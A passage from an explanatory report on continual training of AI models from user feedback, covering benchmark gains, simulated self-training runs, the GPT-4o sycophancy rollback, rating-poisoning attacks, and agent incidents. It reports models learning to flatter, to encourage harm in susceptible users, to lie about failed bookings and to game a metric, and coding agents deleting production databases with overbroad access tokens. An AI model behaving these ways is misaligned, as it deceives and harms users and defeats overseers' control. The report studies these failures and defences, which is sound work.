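|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
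| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

Two other models, from the Olmo3 family, improved slightly on most of the benchmarks. The gains are modest, but they are better evidence that users' messages can improve a model than Liu and colleagues' mixed results with rewritten answers. They didn't come from copying the answers in the logs, which older GPT models had written. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, its score on general requests fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

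If the user's next message contains no feedback, such as an unrelated sum, the hint barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it. But unlike Li and colleagues' SLIFT, this method doesn't try to separate corrections that everyone would want from preferences that only some users have. In another of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a more formal tone in a draft email, and training then makes the model more formal in future work emails.

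Learning one person's wishes is useful if that person has a separate copy of the model. In a test with simulated users who liked short, casual answers, an AI judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. When the researchers reversed the preference after 250 interactions, the model's answers soon changed to match.

Such fast adaptation is also a risk. Kleine Buening and colleagues say the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback, so users could gradually steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour. They suggest that developers might add principles to the hint to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they didn't test this. Their main results come from training on stored conversations, so the benchmarks don't show what would happen if each new model produced the next batch of data.

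### 127 simulated lives

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) tested what happens when small models work by day and retrain every night on their own work. Its 127 runs, which Kongsilp calls lives, each lasted between 14 days and a year.

Most runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone, in a simulated online shop. Each day the model received 30 shopping requests. For each one, it searched for products and either bought something or gave up, and a simulated user reacted. At night, a judge chose the attempts good enough to learn from, and the training software updated an adapter on them and on examples from recent nights. An exam of 50 separate tasks scored the model from 0 to 100, and its starting score was about 13.

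Kongsilp mainly varied the judge, which could be the shop's own record of whether the purchase matched the request, the model itself, or a separate model that was given only the user's request and reaction. Kongsilp built three versions of the separate model. The basic version was trained on an existing set of labelled reactions. The lenient version was trained on reactions labelled by a larger model, including harder cases such as sarcasm. The strict version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not.

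| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no training) | 14 | No real change |
| The true outcome | 63 | Reached 62 within a week and held; 61 after a year in the one life that ran that long |
| The model itself | 27 | Reached 55 by day 7, then fell |
| The model, after hearing the user | 23 | Reached 45 by day 7, then fell; 5 after a year in a separate set of lives |
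| The basic reader, with plain-spoken users | 40 | Four of five lives reached 34–59 |
| The lenient reader, with realistic users | 23 | Two lives reached 55 and 57; three collapsed |
| The strict reader, with realistic users | 45 | Four lives reached 53–60; one collapsed; the average was 15 by day 60 |

Self-judging looked successful for the first week but ultimately failed. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores fell with all four. Failed attempts made up 17–47% of the lessons accepted in the self-judged lives, which may explain the decline, but that share didn't clearly separate the better self-judged lives from the worse ones.

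The lenient reader failed because people are often polite even when the model fails. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave this reaction the top score. Three lives learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, fell to scores of 0–3 the next day and never recovered.

The first night is especially dangerous because a new model fails most of the time. Suppose a model succeeds at 6 of its 30 tasks, and a reader accepts 12% of successes and 1.2% of failures. On average, the reader accepts 0.7 successes and 0.3 failures, so nearly 30% of the attempts the model learns from are failures. Once the model succeeds at 27 tasks, that share falls to about 1% with the same reader. Of the 20 runs judged by one of the three readers, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night,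 and six of those ended with scores of 0–3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

The strict reader made far fewer of these mistakes. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, compared with 15.8% for the lenient one. But it also missed most real successes, because few users gave a clear verdict. It supplied about two lessons a day, whereas the true outcome supplied 20 or more. The four surviving lives declined after day 14 to scores of 9–22 by day 60, although only 2–10% of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. They may have had too few lessons, but some earlier lives held their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

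These results are better evidence of the risk of unattended learning than of what would happen to a large commercial model. The model tested has 0.6 billion parameters and may judge its own work much less accurately than a large one would. What it learned was also unusually simple, mostly to press "Buy Now". It bought something in only 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after training with the true outcome as judge, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the collapsed lives, it had mostly stopped pressing the button.

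The users were simulated too, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The strict reader's labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the polite way of giving up that the lenient reader had misjudged, so the strict reader's improvement on that kind of reaction isn't an independent result. The comparison with the true outcome isn't quite fair either, because the model could retry failed tasks and train on the difference only with the other judges.

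### A reaction contains only what the user knows

The last experiment used a customer-service benchmark, with another company's model playing the customer. Kongsilp's shoppers knew whether they had received the right product, but this customer couldn't see the database in which the agent changed bookings and orders. If the agent used the wrong payment method or broke a rule but said that everything was done, the customer might sincerely thank it.

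The strict reader interpreted the thanks correctly, but 80% of the training examples it chose were failures. After 30 days, the success rate of a 1.7-billion-parameter model had fallen from 23% to 4%. On airline tasks, which the model had trained on, its success rate fell from 25% to 2%, while models that learned from the true outcome ended at 35%.

The evidence for this collapse comes from three lives, and the smaller model declined much less. Learning from the true outcome also lowered the larger model's overall success rate, from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks. So the experiment can't show exactly how much damage the misplaced thanks did. The finding that most of the approved work had failed is more secure because it doesn't depend on how the models trained.

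Interpreting user reactions better can't solve this problem, because the reactions don't show which failures users missed. Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks fail and customers notice 60% of the failures. Training could reduce complaints to zero by preventing the failures that customers notice, which would leave 4% of tasks failing, or by making those failures hard to notice, which would leave 10% failing. The feedback would be the same in both cases. Similarly, a Cursor user who keeps an edit without noticing its security hole sends a positive signal.

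Kongsilp recommends trusting a user's verdict only where the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. For code, these could be tests that the model can't change. For a shop, they could be later returns and cancellations, which reflect information the customer didn't have when thanking the agent. Returns and cancellations take days or weeks to arrive, so a training loop that depends on them can't also update the model every five hours.

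### Where people fit in a fast loop

People can't review all the data in one of Cursor's cycles. One billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for five hours gets through 75,000, or one word in every 10,000. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each conversation can review 30 in that time. If 30 random conversations contain no faults, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Ten reviewers could lower that limit to about 1%, but another checkpoint would be ready by the time they finished.

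Companies that automate other products have reduced people's role in a similar way. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a deployed system in which an AI agent designs changes to a recommendation service and learns from live tests of them. Human experts can block a change that threatens the whole system, but they don't edit the agent's proposals or judge their benefits. *AgentX* (2026) also describes a system for recommendations. It uses live A/B tests to determine whether to keep or roll back a code change, and it can reject a change that breaches fixed limits on other measures.

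*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) reports on an agent that improves a search engine's ranking. The agent could work without human approval at each step because there was a single measure that both people and software could check. But it sometimes raised the measure improperly, for example by making the model larger without saying so, and the team concluded that people had to audit the code.

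Meta's loop was slower and gave people a larger role. Meta released eight public versions in about nine months. Trained annotators supplied the main reward signal. Each new version had to pass automated tests and a review by people trying to make it misbehave, and A/B tests lasted a week.

It is hard to tell how many companies now train generative models on live feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found that many papers labelled "real-world" report only simulations or tests on historical data. It recommends that papers claiming live use document what the system controlled, which safeguards it had and how its effects were measured. The practice may well spread, because *CLaaS* (2026) describes a way to run continual training behind an ordinary chat interface, so that a model improves as people use it. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that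 systems which keep receiving measurable feedback should never stop learning, since a fixed model becomes outdated as the world changes. That is a good reason to keep updating a model, but it doesn't show that the updates can go unsupervised.

In a loop as fast as Cursor's, people are most useful working on the reward and the measures tracked alongside it. Within five hours, an engineer can check how often the model edits, asks questions, makes invalid tool calls or gives up, and compare these rates with those of both the last checkpoint and a fixed earlier one. The comparison with the fixed checkpoint would also help with slow declines like those under Kongsilp's strict reader, where the surviving lives lost about a point a day. Kongsilp's simulation had no such check, and each day began with the adapter the night's training had produced. Restoring the previous adapter after a sharp drop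 would have undone the overnight collapses.

The engineer can also read a few of the outputs that earned the highest rewards, where a reward hack is most likely to appear, and a few that the software discarded, which included Composer's broken tool calls. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects feedback to arrive less often but to cover a complete result. Its update cycles will then have to lengthen, so people will have more time for each update but also more work to check.

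Some of the most valuable checks can be done before the loop starts. Kongsilp had the strict reader judge 292 customer-service conversations before any training. The reader approved 34, but the database showed that 20 of those had failed. A person spending ten minutes on each could have checked all 34 in less than six hours and learned that customers' thanks were not safe to train on.

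## When feedback teaches the model the wrong thing

Kongsilp's simulated users made a small model worse by thanking it when it failed. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. Users' ratings showed what they liked, and training made the model produce more of it. Nobody had attacked the system or misread the ratings.

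### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, combines the promising ones and then evaluates the combined model. The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

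Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article that describes how the company chose the update. OpenAI narrowed many candidates down to the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too readily, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

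OpenAI's own account differs slightly. It says some testers felt the model was off but were more concerned about tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. In either account, the testers had no measurement to support them, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company trusted the A/B results and released HH.

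| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and users soon complain of flattery |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI publishes a first explanation |
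| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes a longer one |

User feedback therefore helped both to cause the fault and to reveal it. Ratings and return visits showed OpenAI that people liked HH on average. The complaints helped reveal the fault partly because they came with examples that anyone could judge. For instance, when a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

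Earlier warnings had come in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails weren't complaints, so a count of complaints would not have included them.

The rollback only partly corrected the problem. OpenAI described the restored version, known as GG, as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

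It is also uncertain how much of the fault came from the thumbs signal. Employees told the Times that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, while OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may have contributed. Neither account includes the obvious test, a comparison with a model trained without the signal.

### How much weight approval can carry

Giving approval more weight can tip training towards flattery, and the tipping point can be well below 50%. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.70 on the main reward and 0.50 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.60 and 0.75. If approval has weight w and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

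honest: 0.70 × (1 − w) + 0.50 × w = 0.70 − 0.20w

flattering: 0.60 × (1 − w) + 0.75 × w = 0.60 + 0.15w.

They are equal when 0.10 = 0.35w, or when w is about 0.29.

| Weight of approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 20% | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 28.6% | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| 35% | 0.630 | 0.653 |
| 50% | 0.600 | 0.675 |

More generally, if the honest answer leads by *a* on the main reward and the flattering one leads by *b* on approval, the flattering answer scores higher overall once the weight on approval, *w*, exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). Even a small lead can teach the model to flatter, because training keeps pushing it towards whichever answer scores higher.

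This also shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose OpenAI had given approval a weight of 25%. The honest answer would still have won, by 0.650 to 0.638. Now suppose that better memory made the flattering answer more personal, which raised its main score from 0.60 to 0.63. Without the approval signal, the honest answer would still have won easily. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.660 to 0.650. (OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, so these figures are only an illustration.)

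The threshold also varies between conversations. If someone shares a business plan they love, flattery might score 0.95 for approval and honesty only 0.40. The flattering answer gets the higher total score once approval has more than about 15% of the weight. A model trained with a 20% weight on approval could remain honest about most things but flatter people about the things they care about most. A test made up mainly of ordinary questions would probably miss this.

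### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes would have helped in April 2025, but they mostly concern what happens after training. OpenAI also said it would revise how it used feedback in training "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In August 2025, it said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, published that month, reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy.

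GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model, and outside experts found it safer. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let users choose a friendlier personality. So a developer can stop rewarding a model for user approval and still face commercial pressure to restore the behaviour that users approved of.

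### Sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy is still common. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They sent each model 60 opening messages about 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, in which the user leaned one way or the other. Every model gave more reasons for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024.

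The result suggests that two years of work on sycophancy haven't removed the more ordinary kind, though an AI model counted the reasons. It doesn't mean that current models are as bad as HH, since supporting someone's leaning is much milder than praising a terrible business idea.

Ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than people expect. In the main experiment, 1,500 participants made decisions with or without advice from a chatbot. The advice favoured their initial leanings, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the reverse. The participants seem to have learned something from the slanted advice, but the benefit almost disappeared when the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic.

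They didn't want the extra sycophancy either, and rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. On that evidence alone, training on approval might look fairly safe.

But users may dislike a model that is much less sycophantic than they are used to. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini three sets of instructions and compared the results with the model's ordinary behaviour. They measured accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions.

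| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | How users rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Least respectful and least satisfying |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the two sycophantic versions |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

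On a five-point scale, users rated the accurate version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. All four versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test where nobody argued with them, which suggests that the accurate version was more accurate because it gave in less often, rather than because it had more knowledge.

Together, the two studies suggest that users' ratings would do little to make current models more sycophantic, but would penalise a developer's attempts to make them much less so. This depends on why people disliked the accurate version, because its instructions affected its tone as well as how readily it agreed, and users may have objected to the tone. If so, a developer could try to make honest answers kinder, although Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggest that training a model to be warmer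 can make it less accurate. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their study can't show whether anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

### Learning to manipulate a minority

Average ratings can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, to earn approval from simulated users. The model talked to these users, another model rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the training software updated the weights. The researchers repeated this until approval stopped rising.

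There were four kinds of conversation, and the model learned to misbehave in all of them:

- **Therapy:** users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking:** a booking tool failed, and the model learned to say that it had worked, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice:** users were unsure about a harmful action, and the model learned to leave out its risks.
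- **Politics:** users had strong opinions, and the model learned to agree even with extreme ones.

Such behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is especially unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users susceptible. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the rest appropriate advice. In the main version, the background information hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or overdependent, but the result didn't depend on that particular clue.

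Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary users approve of 80% of honest answers and 10% of harmful encouragement, while susceptible users approve of 20% of honest answers and 90% of harmful encouragement. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by answering ordinary users honestly and giving susceptible users harmful encouragement.

| What the model does | Average approval |
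|---|---|
| Is honest with everyone | 78.8% |
| Encourages harm with everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages harm only with the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting is the best way to earn approval, and the developer would see approval rise by 1.4 percentage points. If therapy-like conversations made up 1% of traffic, only one response in 5,000 would be harmful. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 random responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one, and would then have to recognise it as harmful.

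The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so these tests didn't help much. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix conventional safety examples into the training data, but harmful behaviour didn't fall by much even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The models did score better on the safety tests, which made the problem harder to notice.

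The second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. The researchers had it judge conversations by a plain instruction, a set of written principles or a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently best. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. In the therapy and political conversations, the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline cases that the filter let through.

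This is historical evidence from small models and artificial users. The researchers found similar effects in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they chose situations where they expected trouble. They thought Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges made their results more credible, but Carroll later helped find the bug that had distorted that experiment's training. The study does show that approval can reward targeting, and that a model can learn to do this without anyone intending it.

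Later work supports its assumption that some real users approve of harmful conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to study over 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when this risk was moderate or severe.

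Users who seemed to have acted on the model's advice or adopted its moral judgements gave much lower ratings than average and often expressed regret. But those who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they still believed it.

Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. The rated conversations come only from people who chose to rate them, and they don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

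The researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, that had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit the risky behaviour, then used the preference model to select among the answers. This selection hardly changed the share of answers that encouraged users to give up their own judgement. The preference model didn't share the apparent bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct the problem either. These results don't show that user feedback has taught a commercial model to target vulnerable people.

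### Malicious ratings

The users in these cases were giving their honest reactions, but others may use ratings to change what a model tells everyone else. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker could do this to a model that trains on user feedback just by writing prompts and rating the answers. The attacker in their experiments couldn't edit the answers or reach the training system.

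The researchers mostly used Zephyr-7B, a small model, and trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions, and afterwards it did so in up to 65%. For fake financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking for ordinary regressions would have missed the problem.

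The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual level of malicious feedback, it didn't repeat the false facts. When half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated them in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to teach. With only 10% malicious ratings, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict facts it has already learned. If so, attackers have the most to gain from feedback on code, where a user may also be least likely to notice a flaw.

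The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share, so a popular product isn't safe just because honest ratings vastly outnumber malicious ones. A hundred malicious ratings were enough for a statistically significant effect on the multiple-choice questions about financial news, and the attack still succeeded 73% of the time when honest ratings outnumbered malicious ones by 100 to one. The researchers attribute this to the malicious ratings all pushing the model in the same direction, while honest ratings about other subjects do little to push it back.

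Those results come from small models trained on every rating, with no screening. With a second training method, the false claims appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. Commercial developers may have defences that outsiders can't test. The study is good evidence that unscreened ratings are dangerous, but it can't show how many such ratings it would take to affect a large commercial model.

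Hillel and colleagues call for stronger defences but don't test any. Their results suggest several. A developer could limit how much each account contributes to training, so that an attacker would need more accounts. With a limit of five ratings per account, for example, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings. The developer could also exclude conversations that look staged, and require support from unconnected users before training on a new factual claim or an unusual way of writing code.

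To find malicious ratings, developers should look for clusters that all favour the same unusual content, then check that content against a reliable source. Checking ratings at random would be much less useful, because if 100 of a million ratings are malicious, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. Developers could also run security tests on code that raters approve before rewarding the model for it. If they record which ratings went into each checkpoint, they can remove any malicious ratings and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

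These defences need people or software to judge whether a claim is true. Letting users respond in words instead of with buttons would not remove that need, because methods such as Kleine Buening and colleagues' are also vulnerable to adversarial feedback.

### Are crude signals to blame?

One could argue that crude signals cause these problems, rather than user feedback itself. A thumbs-up records a momentary reaction but not the reason for it. If developers asked better questions, waited longer and read what people wrote, they might learn what users really value. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction rests on the same idea.

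The reply is right about some of these cases. Complaints with examples revealed what HH's ratings had not shown. In Williams and colleagues' booking conversations, a traveller who arrived at the airport without a ticket would no longer approve of the answer. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted acting on its advice also suggest that people can judge some answers better after seeing the consequences.

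However, HH also did better on daily return visits, a less crude measure than thumbs ratings, so giving return visits more weight could have made the problem worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, but the result is a good reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit.

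More detailed questions may not solve the problem either. Naveed and Fain asked separately about respect, trust and satisfaction after whole conversations, and people still gave the accurate version lower ratings. Delaying the rating doesn't help if the user never discovers that a belief is false. A malicious user can also write a convincing explanation or give the same rating again a month later.

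Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests a different cause, which is that the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. People who ask about their own plans, opinions or work have a stake in the answer. A third party is less likely to be flattered, and the model usually knows much less about them than about the user, so tailoring an answer to them is harder. But a third party may not know what the user wanted, so developers need judgements from both.

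A developer could let user approval decide only between answers whose main scores are within 0.05 of each other, rather than combining approval and the main score in a weighted sum, where enough approval can make up for a worse answer. The flattering answer in the earlier example trails by 0.10, so under this rule it would lose however much users liked it. User feedback would still influence length, tone and similar qualities, where users are often the best judges.

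This rule works only if the main reward can detect what is wrong with the answer. A grader that reads only the conversation has no more reason than the traveller to doubt that a booking succeeded, so it also needs to see the booking record.

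## Failures that feedback reveals too late or not at all

A feedback loop responds to what a model has already done. Even if every rating were honest and every reward well designed, some harm would happen before the correction, and some would never lead to a complaint at all. A developer can estimate the first kind:

harmful actions before correction = actions per hour × failure rate × hours to detection and repair.

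Suppose AI agents carry out 100,000 actions an hour for their users, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. If the developer takes 72 hours to notice and repair the fault, there will be 720 harmful actions. If it takes 15 days, as one of Anthropic's Claude Code bugs did, there will be 3,600.

Much of this harm may happen before anyone starts work on a repair. If people report 1% of the harmful actions and the developer investigates after five reports, about 500 harmful actions will happen before the investigation starts, which takes 50 of the 72 hours. A service with a tenth of the traffic would take 500 hours to get five reports, after the same number of harmful actions. Faster repairs can reduce only the other 220 harmful actions. To reduce the first 500, the developer has to make reporting easier, investigate after fewer reports or look for the failures itself.

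### Actions that nobody can undo

Some actions can do so much harm that even one failure is unacceptable. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the deletion also removed the backups stored with the database and caused a 30-hour outage.

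Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the deleted database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. On the user's computer, it found an access token, a kind of password for software, which gave it control of the whole account. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to cancel such a deletion, but its interface for programs carried it out immediately.

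PocketOS's founder initially understood that Railway couldn't recover the database an AI agent had deleted. Railway restored it within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Others may not have recovered their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. No reviewer could have stopped either deletion partway through.

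Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, which helps people who review an action afterwards. Its own agent also holds destructive changes until the user has reviewed them.

Reviewing an agent's actions before it takes them works even for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. But the review takes time even when nothing is wrong. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person spends a minute on each, the review takes nearly 17 hours. If only deletions, payments and messages to outsiders need approval, and there are ten of these a day, it takes ten minutes, and the person is less likely to start approving everything out of habit.

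A delay takes almost no work until something goes wrong, but then somebody has to notice the problem in time. A car rental business will notice within minutes that its bookings have disappeared, but it might take a year to notice that an archive of old contracts is gone.

It makes sense to use both. If approval stops 70% of bad deletions and staff notice 90% of the rest within 48 hours, only 3% become permanent. The real figure would probably be higher, because someone who has just approved a deletion has little reason to check it again.

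Not giving the agent the power to delete data is a more reliable protection. Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project, but Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma's database software that has no reset command. Prisma is promoting its own product here, and an agent with another route to the database could still delete it, just as the PocketOS agent got around the delay on Railway's website.

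Payments are harder to protect because the money ends up with someone else. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what information each participant received, which can help to settle a dispute, but according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), it doesn't help when an agent buys something its owner didn't approve. Legal protections may not help the owner much either, and Bramwell calls them murky in *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026). A spending limit is therefore more useful than a good record. If an agent can spend at most $100 a day and its owner checks the account every three days, its mistakes can cost no more than $300 before the owner sees them.

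### People who have no button to press

Starting in late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The users got what they asked for, so any ratings they gave were probably good. The people in the photos couldn't rate the images because they weren't part of the conversation.

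The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days and estimated that 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimate for children corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The overall estimate may be too high, because the researchers didn't examine the prompts and couldn't tell whether a photo was already sexual before Grok edited it, as *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out.

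The failure rate was around 65%, and each day of delay in correcting it meant another 270,000 images on average. X restricted the feature on 14 January, more than two weeks after the wave began, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress people after that.

The company was slow to act on Grok's sexualized images, even though they were public and regulators around the world were protesting. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool was still operating in the United States with limited government intervention. A better feedback button would have made little difference, because the company already knew about the problem from the many complaints it was receiving.

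People outside the conversation need a way to complain that doesn't require them to use the product or accept its terms. Victims who asked Grok to delete an image may have bound themselves to sue in a court its owner chose. But a complaint channel helps only those who know about the image, so the developer should also screen outputs for this kind of harm before anyone sees them, whether or not the user would object.

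When a developer won't do this, regulators have to provide the remedy. In September 2026, the British online safety regulator warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images (Ofcom, 2026). As the EU's ban on tools that make such images took effect in December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) asked whether Europe needs more AI regulation or enforcement of the rules it already has. The Grok case is a good argument for enforcement, since regulators did not lack information about the harm.

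Outsiders could measure this harm because Grok posted its images publicly. Most third-party harm is harder to see. A manager might be pleased with a chatbot's quick summary of 50 job applications, even if it leaves out one applicant's best qualification. The applicant will never see the summary, and the manager has no reason to complain.

### Harm too small for anyone to notice

AI can also harm its own users in ways too small for any of them to recognise. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how incident reports could capture harm spread over thousands of people that may be unobservable in any one of them. Political persuasion is an obvious possible example, because a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side.

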